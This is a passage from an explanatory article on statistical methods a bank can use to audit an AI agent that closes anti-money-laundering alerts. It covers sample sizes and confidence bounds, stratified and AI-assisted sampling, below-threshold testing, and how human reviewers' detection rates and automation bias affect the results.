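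The same paper warns that a cautious bound can mislead someone who uses it in a later decision. Suppose reviewers found ten errors in 5,000 cases closed by analysts and none in 500 closed by a new agent. The upper bounds are 0.34% for the analysts and 0.6% for the agent. A manager who treated these bounds as error rates would conclude that the agent was worse, but its bound is higher only because fewer of its cases were reviewed.

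Priors have a weakness too. People disagree about them, and even priors meant to reflect no opinion give different bounds. The simplest treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely and nearly reproduces the rule of three. Tuyl and colleagues found that only one other common choice agrees with the rule. The popular Jeffreys prior gives a bound of about 0.38% after 500 clean reviews, which would let the bank claim recall of 68% instead of 57%. The rule of three has an advantage for a bank reporting to its regulator, because nobody can adjust it to get a better figure.

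Past results are also weaker evidence once the software changes. A bank can reach 3,000 reviews by doing 500 a month for six months, but only if the agent worked in much the same way throughout. The OCC limits conclusions from a sample to the period the sample was drawn from. In one of its examples, examiners test only loans from the last six months because the bank changed its policies and controls six months earlier. For the same reason, a bank should start a new count when it updates its agent.

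### Why the percentage hardly matters

Suppose two other banks have the same error rate of 0.2%. The smaller closes 10,000 alerts a month, 20 of them wrongly, and the larger closes 1,000,000, 2,000 of them wrongly. Each reviews 500 closed alerts, which is 5% of the small bank's closures and 0.05% of the large bank's. The chance of finding no errors is still almost the same, at 36% for the small bank and 37% for the large one. That chance depends on how many files the reviewers open and how common errors are among the closed alerts. The number of unopened files has almost no effect.

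The OCC's formula does not include the size of the population, and the PCAOB says the number of items has "virtually no effect on sample size unless population is very small". That exception matters only when reviewers read a large share of the closed cases. If a bank closes 1,000 alerts and reviews 500 without finding an error, the upper bound is four wrongful closures, or 0.4%, rather than the 0.6% that applies to a large population.

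If banks had to review 2% of the cases AI closed, a small bank that reviewed 200 cases and found no errors could rule out an error rate above 1.5% with 95% confidence, while a large bank that reviewed 20,000 and found none could rule out a rate above 0.015%.

A large bank still has a reason to review more cases. After 500 clean reviews, the bound on the rate of wrongful closures is the same for both banks, but the small bank could have 60 wrongful closures and the large one 6,000.

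The rarity of cases that need action matters more than the size of the bank. To show that recall is at least R, a bank with no errors in its sample needs about

n ≈ 3 × closures × R ÷ (correct escalations × (1 − R))

For the invented bank and a recall of 80%, this gives the 1,500 in the table. If the bank doubled in size, closures and correct escalations would both double, and the number of reviews needed would stay the same. But if the agent closed the same 100,000 alerts and made only 80 correct escalations, the bank would need 15,000 clean reviews to show a recall of 80%. After 500 clean reviews, it could rule out only a recall below 12%.

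### Acceptance sampling

Factories faced the same problem a century ago. Dodge and Romig (1929) worked on telephone equipment for the Bell System. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, they asked how much inspection a manufacturer should pay for when it delivers parts in batches, or lots. In their method, the inspector takes a random sample from the lot and counts the defective pieces. If the count is no higher than a fixed acceptance number, the lot passes. Otherwise, the inspector examines every remaining piece.

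Dodge and Romig pointed out that, without information on how often the factory makes bad lots, no sampling plan can guarantee the customer that only a small share of delivered lots will be bad. They therefore set a limit on the Consumer's Risk, their term for the chance that a lot passes when it contains just as many defects as the customer will tolerate. A bank does not know how often its agent makes mistakes, so a sample of closures can give it only the same kind of guarantee.

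In one factory example, a lot has 1,000 pieces, the customer tolerates 5% defective, and the factory normally produces 1% defective. For a Consumer's Risk of 10%, the plan with the least inspection is to sample 130 pieces and accept the lot if no more than three are defective. The inspector examines an average of 164 pieces per lot because an occasional good lot fails and needs a full check.

Wartime demand for reliable equipment then spread the method. *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982) describes how plans for checking war material, many of them by Bell Laboratories staff, grew into a US military standard. Vandenbemden (2026) traces the current international standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), back to that US standard. The ISO standard, published in a new edition in January, covers records and administrative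 procedures as well as manufactured goods.

For a bank, the lot could be one month's closures. Suppose it reviews 500 and allows at most one wrongful closure. The chance of passing depends on the true error rate:

| True closure error rate | Chance that the month passes |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.2% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 29% |
| 1% | 4% |

The plan usually stops an agent with a 1% error rate. But an agent with a 0.2% error rate, which the bank may consider acceptable, will still fail about one month in four. Under Dodge and Romig's rule, the bank would then have to read the other 99,500 files, which would take over 16,000 hours at ten minutes each. No bank would do that three times a year for an agent that was working normally, so it would probably loosen the plan or ignore the result.

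A larger sample separates the two agents better. With 1,000 reviews and at most four errors allowed, the agent with a 0.2% error rate passes 95% of the time, and the agent with a 1% error rate passes only 3% of the time. Dodge and Romig also described double sampling, in which a poor first sample leads to a second one before anyone inspects the whole lot. This usually takes less work on average than single sampling, and it would suit a bank because most months would need only the first sample.

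Smaller differences take more reviews to detect. Suppose the bank wants to detect a doubling in the rate of wrongful closures, from 0.2% to 0.4%, with a plan that passes an agent 95% of the time at the lower rate and only 5% of the time at the higher one. It would have to review about 7,900 closures a month and allow up to 22 errors. Reading that many cases would take about 1,300 hours.

ISO's standard adds rules for changing the amount of inspection over time. If quality gets worse, the inspector moves to a stricter plan or stops accepting lots on the basis of samples. If quality stays good, the inspector may take smaller samples or skip some lots. Banks could review far fewer cases this way, but the standard is meant for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one process. An agent with a new underlying model is arguably a new process, so the bank should not use the old version's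 good results to justify a smaller sample.

### How soon a sample reveals a fault

Suppose an update raises the agent's closure error rate from 0.2% to 1%, and the bank reviews 25 randomly chosen new closures every day. The chance that 299 reviewed closures include no error is 0.99^299, or about 5%. So the bank has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrongful closure within 299 reviews, which take 12 days. By then the agent will have closed about 40,000 more alerts, about 400 of them wrongly. About half the time, the bank will see an error within three days.

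An error rate of 1% is very serious at this bank. Only 1,000 alerts need action in a normal month, so if the agent still closes 100,000, it can reach 1% only by wrongly closing all 1,000. The bank would probably notice that without a sample, because its investigators would stop receiving cases worth investigating. The sample is more useful when the agent keeps making its 800 correct escalations but begins to miss a new kind of laundering. Wrongful closures could then rise from 200 to 1,000 while the cases reaching investigators looked the same.

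One error is also weak evidence that the error rate has risen. At the old rate of 0.2%, 299 reviews would contain at least one wrongful closure 45% of the time. If the bank waits for three errors in 299 reviews before raising an alarm, false alarms fall to about 2%, but it will miss the jump to 1% in 42% of such samples. If it waits for five errors, however many reviews that takes, an agent with a 1% error rate will run for an average of 20 days before the alarm.

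A smaller rise in the error rate is harder to detect. If the rate rises only to 0.4%, the bank needs 748 reviews, or 30 days, for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Even if the agent had not changed, the bank would find at least one error in the same period 78% of the time.

Reviewers can consider the nature and cause of each failure as well as the number, as the PCAOB tells auditors to do. If the first wrongful closure after an update shows that the agent misread a field it used to read correctly, the bank has good reason to act without waiting for more errors.

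The bank can also do its reviews sooner after an update. It closes about 3,300 alerts a day. If the error rate had risen to 1% after an update, reviewing 299 of the first day's closures would give the bank a 95% chance of finding at least one error that day. This would take about 50 hours, the same as 12 days of reviewing 25 files a day, but it would leave about 33 wrongful closures to find and correct instead of 400.

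## Which closed cases to review

The invented bank can review 500 closed cases a month, and a simple random sample of that size contains, on average, one of its 200 wrongful closures. The bank could find more by reviewing suspect cases at a higher rate. It must then record how much higher, so that it can correct for the difference when it estimates the total number of wrongful closures.

Simple random sampling also covers small groups poorly. If one product accounts for 500 of the 100,000 closures, a random sample of 500 files will include two or three from that product on average, and none in 8% of months.

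### Splitting the closures into groups

In stratified sampling, the bank divides its closed cases into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. It could group them by product, customer type, the agent's reason for closing, or agent version.

Suppose the bank's agent gives each alert a suspicion score and closes every alert that scores below a threshold. Most of the closed alerts score far below the threshold, and a tenth score just below it.

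| Group | Closures | Wrongful closures | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low score | 90,000 | 45 | 0.05% |
| Near the threshold | 10,000 | 155 | 1.55% |

A proportional split gives each group its share of the 500 reviews, so 450 go to the low scores and 50 to the files near the threshold. On average, reviewers would find 0.2 errors in the first batch and 0.8 in the second, for a total of 1.0, the same as with simple random sampling. The standard error, which measures how far the estimated total typically falls from the true 200, is about 199 cases, compared with 200 for simple random sampling, so grouping the cases this way barely improves the estimate.

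The split that gives the smallest standard error, which statisticians call Neyman allocation, is

n_h = n × (N_h × S_h) ÷ (sum of N × S over all groups)

Here n is the total number of reviews, n_h is the number of reviews for group h, and N_h is the number of closures in that group. S_h is the group's standard deviation, which for a yes-or-no result is √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the group's error rate. A group therefore gets more reviews if it is larger or if its review results are harder to predict.

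For the low scores, N × S is 90,000 × 0.0224, or about 2,012. For the files near the threshold it is 10,000 × 0.1235, or about 1,235. The low scores get 2,012 ÷ 3,247 of the reviews, which is 310, and the other group gets 190. The standard error of the estimated total is

√(sum over groups of N_h² × S_h² ÷ n_h) ≈ 145 cases

The expected number of errors found rises to about 3.1. A simple random sample would need about 950 reviews to match that standard error.

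| Reviews (low score / near threshold) | Expected finds | Standard error | Upper 95% bound on low-score errors if reviewers find none there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 / 50 | 1.0 | 199 | 600 |
| 310 / 190 | 3.1 | 145 | 870 |
| 250 / 250 | 4.0 | 149 | 1,070 |
| 0 / 500 | 7.8 | none available | none available |

The formula needs error rates that the bank does not know in advance. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) consider the formula generally infeasible for monitoring deployed models, because estimating each group's variance would take many human judgements. A bank with a year of past reviews is better placed to estimate the error rates, and small mistakes in those estimates matter little, since an even split does almost as well as the best one.

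A large mistake does more harm. If there were 450 wrongful closures among the low-score cases instead of 45, the 310/190 split would have a standard error of about 370 cases, worse than the 350 or so from the proportional split. Moving reviews away from the low scores also raises the number of errors that could exist there without reviewers finding any, as the last column of the table shows. A bank that mainly wants to prove that its recall is high may therefore prefer to review more low-score files than the formula suggests.

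### Weighting the finds

After an uneven draw, the bank has to estimate each group separately and add the results:

estimated total = sum over groups of N_h × (errors found ÷ files reviewed)

If reviewers find three errors among the 190 files near the threshold and none among the 310 low-scoring files, the estimate is 10,000 × 3/190, or about 158 wrongful closures. Pooling the samples would instead give three errors in 500, a rate of 0.6%, or 600 wrongful closures. In an average month, pooling would overstate the total about threefold because the bank reviewed a larger share of the files where errors were common. A manager could also make the agent appear to improve by moving reviews back to the low-scoring files.

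The weighted estimate is unbiased, meaning it would average 200 over many samples, but a single month's estimate can be far off. Each low-score file represents about 290 closures. In 86% of months, reviewers will find no low-score errors, so the estimate will include none. In the other months, each low-score error they find will add about 290 cases to the estimate.

The bank can also use importance sampling, which gives each file its own chance of selection based on its score, instead of sampling by group. Each wrongful closure that reviewers find then counts as 1 ÷ (its chance of selection) cases. One with a 5% chance counts as 20 cases, and one with a 0.1% chance counts as 1,000, which is five times the bank's true total of wrongful closures.

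The bank can limit these jumps by choosing part of the sample without regard to the score. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which estimates how often language models fail on tasks they nearly always get right, uses this method under the name defensive sampling. If the bank drew half of its 500 files uniformly at random, every closure would have at least a 0.25% chance of selection, so no find could count for more than 400 closures.

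Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, who work at Amazon, compared these designs on six datasets. The dataset most like a bank's closures had 342,035 cases and a model that misclassified 0.44% of them. With 500 human labels, stratified sampling was 2.6 times as efficient as simple random sampling, importance sampling was 4.2 times as efficient, and a combination of the two was 6.3 times as efficient. A simple random sample would have needed about 3,150 labels to match the combination. With 2,500 labels, importance sampling alone did slightly better than the combination.

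The gains depended heavily on the data. Grouping images of handwritten digits by the digit the model had predicted gave no improvement, and weighting by a poor score on a small breast cancer dataset did slightly worse than random selection. The tests also assumed that every label was correct, but a second reading of a bank file often does not establish the correct answer.

### Errors that the score cannot reveal

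If all 500 reviews went to cases near the threshold, as in the table's last row, reviewers would find almost eight errors a month and could correct every one. But they would open none of the 45 low-score files that the agent closed wrongly, and those errors may be more worrying because the agent was confident about them.

If the agent has learned to treat any cash deposit near a street festival as innocent, it will close the alert on a launderer's restaurant and give the case a low score for the same reason. Sampling by that score then makes reviewers less likely to see the mistake. A score from another model might help, but that model also has gaps, which the bank can't list in advance. Random selection avoids this problem because a file's chance of review does not depend on anyone's idea of what an error looks like. With 310 random low-score reviews a month, the bank has an 84% chance of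 finding at least one of these errors within a year.

Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, ran a test with very similar numbers. They estimated the fraud rate among 142,404 credit card transactions, 223 of them fraudulent, by several methods that each used labels for only 2.5% of the transactions. Each method's 95% confidence intervals should contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated trials. With uniform random selection, the intervals contained it 92% of the time. With three methods that used a model's scores to choose transactions, they contained it only 63%, 65% and 82% of the time.

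The model had given 39 of the 223 frauds less than a 1% chance of being fraud. A sample that misses these cases produces an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow. Wu and colleagues suspect that this, along with the rarity of fraud, explains the failures. The score-guided methods spread half of the selection probability evenly over all transactions, but this random element was not enough, at least with about 3,560 labels.

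A bank would do better to keep a separate random sample and calculate its bound from that sample alone. Each month it might read 300 random files and 200 near the threshold. It would expect to find 3.7 errors, most of them near the threshold, and over a year it would have 3,600 random reviews to estimate the error rate from.

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) describes a similar arrangement at the US Internal Revenue Service. The agency conducts research audits on a stratified random sample of returns to estimate how much tax people fail to pay, and operational audits on returns it suspects, to collect the money. It also uses the research audit results to train one of the systems that choose returns for operational audits, so the random sample helps correct the targeting.

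### Targeted reviews and later events

A bank that knows of a weakness can search for the cases it may have affected. Suppose it finds 120 closures in which the agent relied on a nearby festival to justify closing the case. Reviewers read all 120 and find that 30 were wrong. They also read 500 files drawn at random from the other 99,880 closures and find one error.

The correct estimate is about 230 wrongful closures. The bank has read all of the 120 files, so they contribute exactly 30 errors. The random sample had 1 error in 500 files, which implies about 200 errors in the other 99,880 cases. Pooling the results instead gives 31 errors in 620 files, or 5%, which overstates the total as 5,000.

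The bank can do this calculation because it knows how it chose the 120 files. Often a bank doesn't know this, for instance when an experienced investigator picks files that look odd. *VAT tax gap prediction* (2019), on unpaid value-added tax in Italy, has this problem with tax audits. The criteria for choosing firms are confidential, so researchers do not know any firm's chance of selection and cannot use it to correct the sample. A bank should correct the errors an investigator finds by picking odd-looking files, but count them separately from its error rate.

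Later events can also prompt a review. The police may ask about a customer whose alert the bank closed, another bank may report receiving stolen money from the account, or an insurer may lose an appeal over a claim that its software denied. These events bring new information. A reviewer rereading the restaurant's file may find the festival explanation convincing, but a police inquiry could show that the restaurant was closed that week.

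The bank still has to judge the closure by what it could have known at the time. If nothing in its records contradicted the explanation, the agent may have made a reasonable decision that turned out badly. Reviewers should also check whether the bank could have obtained the missing fact.

Event-based reviews cannot replace sampling, particularly in money laundering. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) notes that laundering has no direct victims, so it may go undetected for longer than card or wire fraud. Police inquiries also depend on what the police are investigating, so a year without any is weak evidence that the agent is closing cases correctly.

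### Activity that never raised an alert

Every method so far starts from closed alerts. If the bank read all 100,000 of them and found no errors, it would still learn nothing about customers whose activity never raised an alert. The restaurant's rule counts only cash deposits between $8,000 and $10,000, so an owner who deposits $7,900 each time never triggers it, and there is no closed case to sample.

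Launderers have a reason to look for such gaps. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023) explains that US banks generally set confidential thresholds below the public $10,000 reporting limit, and that a criminal who learned one could keep transactions below it. The study examined a bank that had changed its threshold and found that the distribution of transactions did not change afterwards, which suggests that launderers there were not following the threshold.

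Below-the-line testing checks the activity just beneath a threshold. Deloitte's *Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems* describes the basic procedure, in which the bank lowers a threshold and analysts review the additional alerts. For the restaurant's rule it could work like this:

1. The bank lowers the bottom of the range from $8,000 to $7,000 in a test copy of the monitoring system.
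2. It runs the changed rule on the last three months of transactions.
3. It removes everything that had already raised an alert. Say 3,000 new alerts remain.
4. It draws a random 300 of them, and analysts investigate each one as they would a live alert.
5. It counts the cases that call for a suspicious activity report (SAR), and files those reports.
6. If there were three, it estimates that the old threshold missed about 30 cases in three months. It then considers lowering the threshold and repeats the test from the new one.

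If the analysts find no missed cases in the 300, the rule of three still allows for about 30 among the 3,000. If they reviewed only 30 files and found none, it would allow for about 300 missed cases.

How far to lower the threshold is partly a matter of judgement. Abrigo, which sells anti-money-laundering software, suggests that a bank with a rule for wire transfers of $50,000 or more might start the test at $40,000. Banks also run the opposite test, above the line, to see what they would miss if they raised a threshold. Deloitte warns that missed suspicious activity is hard to put a monetary value on, while extra alerts obviously take up analysts' time.

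This gives the people running the test a reason to want a clean result. Deloitte advises banks not to let the aim of saving money influence how analysts judge the extra alerts. According to BankersOnline's *Standards for effective AML transaction testing* (2019), examiners test transactions below the threshold, and regulators have taken enforcement action against institutions that let the number of available staff determine the results. U.S. Bank is the best-known example. A bank can reduce the temptation by mixing the test cases into the ordinary queue, so analysts do not know which decisions could lead to more work.

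People can use the same test to check the threshold between closing and escalating. If the agent closes everything below a score of 50, they can investigate a sample of alerts that scored between 40 and 50.

Below-the-line testing covers only activity just below an existing rule's threshold, so it can't test for a kind of laundering that the bank has no rule for. Jaundoo (2018), in *Risks and Controls for AML Monitoring Systems*, recommends matching each risk in the bank's own risk assessment, and each known laundering method, to a rule or a manual check. Jaundoo also suggests investigating rules that never produce alerts, and comparing SARs that began with the monitoring system to those that began with a staff referral. If branch employees keep reporting something that the system does not flag, the bank probably has a gap in its monitoring.

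Even this depends on someone having thought of the risk. To avoid that dependence, an investigator can take a random sample of customers and read their statements from scratch. This is similar to what US examiners do when they start from accounts, but it takes a lot of time because most customers are honest and their accounts are long.

### Combining AI judgements with human ones

A bank could have a second AI system reread all 100,000 closed files at little cost. Its judgements will contain mistakes, so the bank cannot simply count the files it flags. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses a random sample of human reviews to correct the count:

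estimated error rate = (1/N) × Σ f + (1/n) × Σ (y − f)

The first sum covers all N closures, and f is 1 for each closure the AI considers wrong and 0 for the others. The second sum covers only the n files that people reviewed, and y is the reviewer's judgement. It measures the average difference between the AI's judgements and the reviewers'. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator.

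The estimate is unbiased even if the second system is poor, but it may be very imprecise. Suppose the second system flags 900 closures. It is right about 140 of them and misses the bank's other 60 wrongful closures. Its count gives an error rate of 0.9%. If the 500 human reviews include four of its false flags and no missed errors, the correction is −4/500, or −0.8%, and the estimate is 0.1%. With five false flags, the estimate would be −0.1%, which is impossible.

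For this bank, the standard error of the PPI estimate is about 400 cases, twice what it would be with 500 human reviews alone, because the AI's 760 false flags added more noise than its 140 correct flags removed.

A later version, PPI++, multiplies the AI's contribution by a factor λ, which is small when the AI's judgements say little about the reviewers':

estimated error rate = average y in the sample + λ × (average f over all closures − average f in the sample)

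The best λ is the covariance of y and f divided by the variance of f, which is about 0.15 here. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of human labels needed falls by about R², the square of the correlation between the AI's judgements and the human ones. In the example, the correlation is 0.33 and R² is 0.11, so the bank would need about 11% fewer reviews, or 445 instead of 500.

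The bank has to estimate λ from the same small set of human reviews, which Mani and colleagues show can make PPI++ less accurate than human labels alone. For normally distributed data, a basic version of the method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), or 0.045 with 500 reviews. The bank's AI is well above that threshold, but wrongful closures are far from normally distributed. In the 37% of months when a random sample of 500 contains no errors, the estimated λ is zero, and so is the estimated error rate, with no margin of error. The bank would still need the rule of three in those months.

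The bank can get more from the second AI by using its flags to help choose which files people read. If the bank samples the 900 flagged closures separately from the other 99,100, the allocation formula assigns 59 reviews to the flagged group and 441 to the rest. Reviewers would then expect to find about nine errors instead of one, and the standard error would drop from 200 to about 124.

Active inference combines both uses. Each closure has its own chance π of human review, and ξ is 1 if a person reviews it and 0 if not:

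estimated error rate = (1/N) × Σ [f + (y − f) × ξ/π]

Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, explain that the best probability of review, π, is proportional to the size of the AI's likely mistake on that file. In practice people use the AI's own uncertainty instead, but language models are often overconfident, so π can be tiny for a file the AI has badly misjudged. If that file is selected, its weight ξ/π is enormous and the estimate becomes erratic. In one test on opinion-survey data, with a model trained on few examples, sampling by the AI's uncertainty did worse than random selection.

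Li and colleagues therefore mix the active rule with the uniform one, using early labels to set the mix. The mixed method was essentially never worse than either rule alone in their tests, but those tests estimated outcomes far more common than one in 500, such as approval of a presidential candidate. The card-fraud test by Wu and colleagues is a better guide to what might happen at a bank, and the score-guided intervals failed badly in it. Wu and colleagues also tested plain PPI with random selection, which had the same 92% coverage as the sample without any AI.

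These methods require the bank to know every file's chance of review and to give every closure a chance above zero. The reviewers' judgements must be right, because the formulas correct the AI towards whatever they decide. The AI's judgements must also be independent of the reviews used in the estimate. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that if the same data are used to train the model and to make the estimate, the model's mistakes look smaller than they are and the intervals are too narrow. A bank that retrains its checking system on last month's reviews can use it on this month's closures, but should not use it to re-estimate last month's error rate.

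*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) finds that the benefit depends on how often the cheap rater is wrong, how much the expensive rater's judgements vary, and how unevenly the cheap rater's errors are spread. Uneven errors are the most promising factor for banks, since people could concentrate on cash if a checking system were reliable on card payments but poor on cash. Work has also begun on recall, or the true positive rate, which is the measure banks most need. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extends PPI to this measure.

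Some systems monitor an AI without human labels by tracking changes in its inputs or scores. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that these methods can signal a possible change in performance but cannot measure its size. A bank could use such a signal to decide when to draw an extra sample.

### After a reviewer finds a wrongful closure

The bank should reopen the case and, if the activity calls for a SAR, file one on time. It then needs to find out why the agent closed the case, because the cause determines what else to check. The agent may have misread a field, lacked a record, followed a bad instruction, or weighed the evidence badly. If a second reviewer thinks the closure was reasonable, the bank should record the disagreement.

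**Tracing similar cases.** Suppose the agent accepted the festival explanation without checking the date. The bank searches for every closure in which the agent gave that explanation and finds 1,200 over six months. Reviewers read a random 200. If ten are wrong, there are probably about 60 wrong closures among the 1,200, and the bank should read the remaining 1,000. If none are wrong, there could still be about 18 among the 1,200, and whether to continue depends on how serious those errors might be.

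**Suspending automatic closure.** People could decide the 1,200 cases, which amount to 200 a month, in about 33 hours a month. Sending them all 100,000 closures would probably create a backlog in which new errors went unnoticed. The bank should therefore be able to switch off automatic closure for one type of alert, customer or explanation. It should stop the agent entirely if it cannot tell which cases a fault affects, or if the fault lies in something every case relies on, such as the customer's identity. The bank can make that decision well more easily if it has written down the conditions beforehand, when nobody is worrying about the backlog.

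When reviewers do not know the cause, more random reviews can show whether the error rate has risen, but they can also distort the reported rate. Suppose a bank reviews 500 files each month, adds another 500 only if it finds an error, and then divides all the errors by all the files. If the true error rate is 0.2%, the bank will report about 0.16% on average, because the extra files lower the average rate in months with errors, while months without errors stay at zero. The bank can avoid this by calculating the month's rate from the first 500 files only and using the extra files to investigate.

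If the fault has affected many cases, the bank carries out a lookback, re-examining past activity from the date the fault began, which may be months before anyone found it. Treliant, a consultancy that carries out lookbacks, says the work includes planning, checking that the data are complete, choosing rules and thresholds, investigating the cases, keeping thorough case files, and reporting.

The data checks are easy to neglect. In Jaundoo's example, a bank loads wire transfers into its monitoring system once a week, so a rule that runs once a month may cover only three weeks of them. A lookback on the same incomplete data would miss the same transfers again. If a fault suppressed alerts before they became cases, the lookback has to start from transactions, because the closed files would not include those alerts.

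## How well people catch wrongful closures

The calculations so far assume that reviewers recognise every wrongful closure they read. Suppose instead that they recognise only 70% of those they examine. At the invented bank, whose true closure error rate is 0.2%, they will report on average

observed rate = 0.2% × 0.7 = 0.14%

A bank that knows its reviewers' detection rate can reverse the calculation:

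true rate = observed rate ÷ detection rate = 0.14% ÷ 0.7 = 0.2%

Among 100,000 closures, the correction raises the estimate from 140 wrongful closures to 200 and lowers recall from 85% to 80%. If reviewers check 500 cases and find no wrongful closures, the correction still raises the upper bound on the error rate from 0.6% to about 0.86% and reduces the lowest recall consistent with the sample from 57% to 48%.

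Reviewers also raise false alarms, objecting to closures that were right. If f is the share of correct closures they object to, then

true rate = (observed rate − f) ÷ (detection rate − f)

Even a small false-alarm rate, f, matters when errors are rare. If f is 0.1%, the reviewers would report an error rate of 0.24% instead of 0.14%, and a bank that only divided by 0.7 would conclude that the true rate was 0.34% instead of 0.2%. A senior investigator can remove most false alarms by rereading every file the reviewers flagged, since there are few of them. Nobody rereads the files the reviewers passed, so the bank still has to correct for misses.

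To measure reviewers' detection rate, the bank needs files with known answers. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 wrongful closures, the estimate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 82%. An observed wrongful closure rate of 0.14% could then mean a true rate between 0.17% and 0.25%. Researchers sometimes have to assume a detection rate. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food assistance, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors an AI flags, then repeats the calculation with 60% and 100%.

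Experiments suggest that even 70% may be too high. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and about a quarter of their judgements were of ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. At those rates, reviewers of 500 closed alerts would have a 44% chance of catching the single wrongful closure and would object to about 50 correct ones. The experts also seldom acted on their doubts, revising their own ratings 21% of the time when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right.

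### Agreeing with the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal consequences of naming this bias in EU law.

Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect in 27 radiologists, in an experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the clearest estimate of it. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

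| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. A bank analyst who confirms an agent's closures is in a similar position but has more reason to trust the machine, because the invented bank's agent is wrong about one closure in 500, while the suggestions in the main part of the experiment were wrong 30% of the time. But the radiologists had to choose among several neighbouring categories, and a bad suggestion can easily move someone by one step on a scale. An analyst might be less easily led to accept a closure that the records plainly contradict.

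Studies of other medical decisions suggest the same, in less detail. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study in which 223 health professionals were much less accurate with wrong AI recommendations than without AI. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomised trial in which physicians showed automation bias when a language model gave them wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* randomised the AI risk estimates that 20 radiology residents saw alongside written breast-imaging cases. More training seemed to protect residents strongly, with an odds ratio of 0.09, but 20 people are too few to establish the size of the effect. Because the cases were written, the task was closer to reading an alert file than reading a mammogram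 would be.

People can also rely on AI too little. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy in 2023. Each chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of real applicants, and earned money according to how one chosen applicant had performed. The researchers randomly assigned 474 participants to receive recommendations from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, 477 to receive them from an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans, and 460 to decide without AI.

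The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them which they were using. They followed neither closely. When the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their subjects showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The advice still affected their choices. They favoured women without AI, lost that preference with the fair AI, and favoured men with the discriminatory AI.

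Physicians have ignored good advice too. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own.

A reviewer of closed alerts probably resembles Dratsch's radiologists more than Gaudeul's lenders. A lender choosing between two applicants does the same amount of work whichever one they pick. Rejecting a closure takes a reviewer more work than accepting it, because they have to explain why and perhaps argue with the team that runs the agent.

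People may check an AI's work less carefully when the AI is better. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes a recruiting study that found people "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when using a higher-quality one. If this holds in banks, an update that halves an agent's errors could also reduce the share of the remaining errors that people catch.

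### Whether the AI's reasons help

An agent that closes the restaurant's alert normally writes down its reasons. Reading them before deciding saves the reviewer time but may not help the reviewer find mistakes. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites three studies in which AI explanations made people agree with the answer more often, whether or not it was correct. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) adds that the trust people report can differ from how much they rely on the AI, so a bank cannot depend on reviewers' own accounts of how critically they read.

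*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) draws on earlier work showing that explanations help only when people can verify the answer, and that people verify only when it takes little enough effort. For example, if the agent writes that the restaurant made the same deposits during last year's festival and links to the statement, a reviewer can check that in a minute. A claim that the deposits fit the customer's profile gives the reviewer nothing definite to check.

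Even good links lead only to records the agent chose. If it never looked at the card takings, its explanation won't mention them, and a reviewer who checks every link will still miss the problem. (Whether the written reasons reflect how the agent really reached its decision is a separate matter.)

A common precaution is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions. According to *Justified or Just Convincing?*, they reduce over-reliance by making people more sceptical of the AI, but don't make them better at telling when it is wrong. A bank might still use them, because a needless objection does far less harm than a missed wrongful closure.

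### Looking for something that is almost never there

Even reviewers who didn't know the agent's decision would have trouble catching wrongful closures, because people miss a larger share of what they search for when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that Wolfe and colleagues first demonstrated this "low-prevalence effect" in visual search. People missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of images, and 30% when they appeared in 1%.

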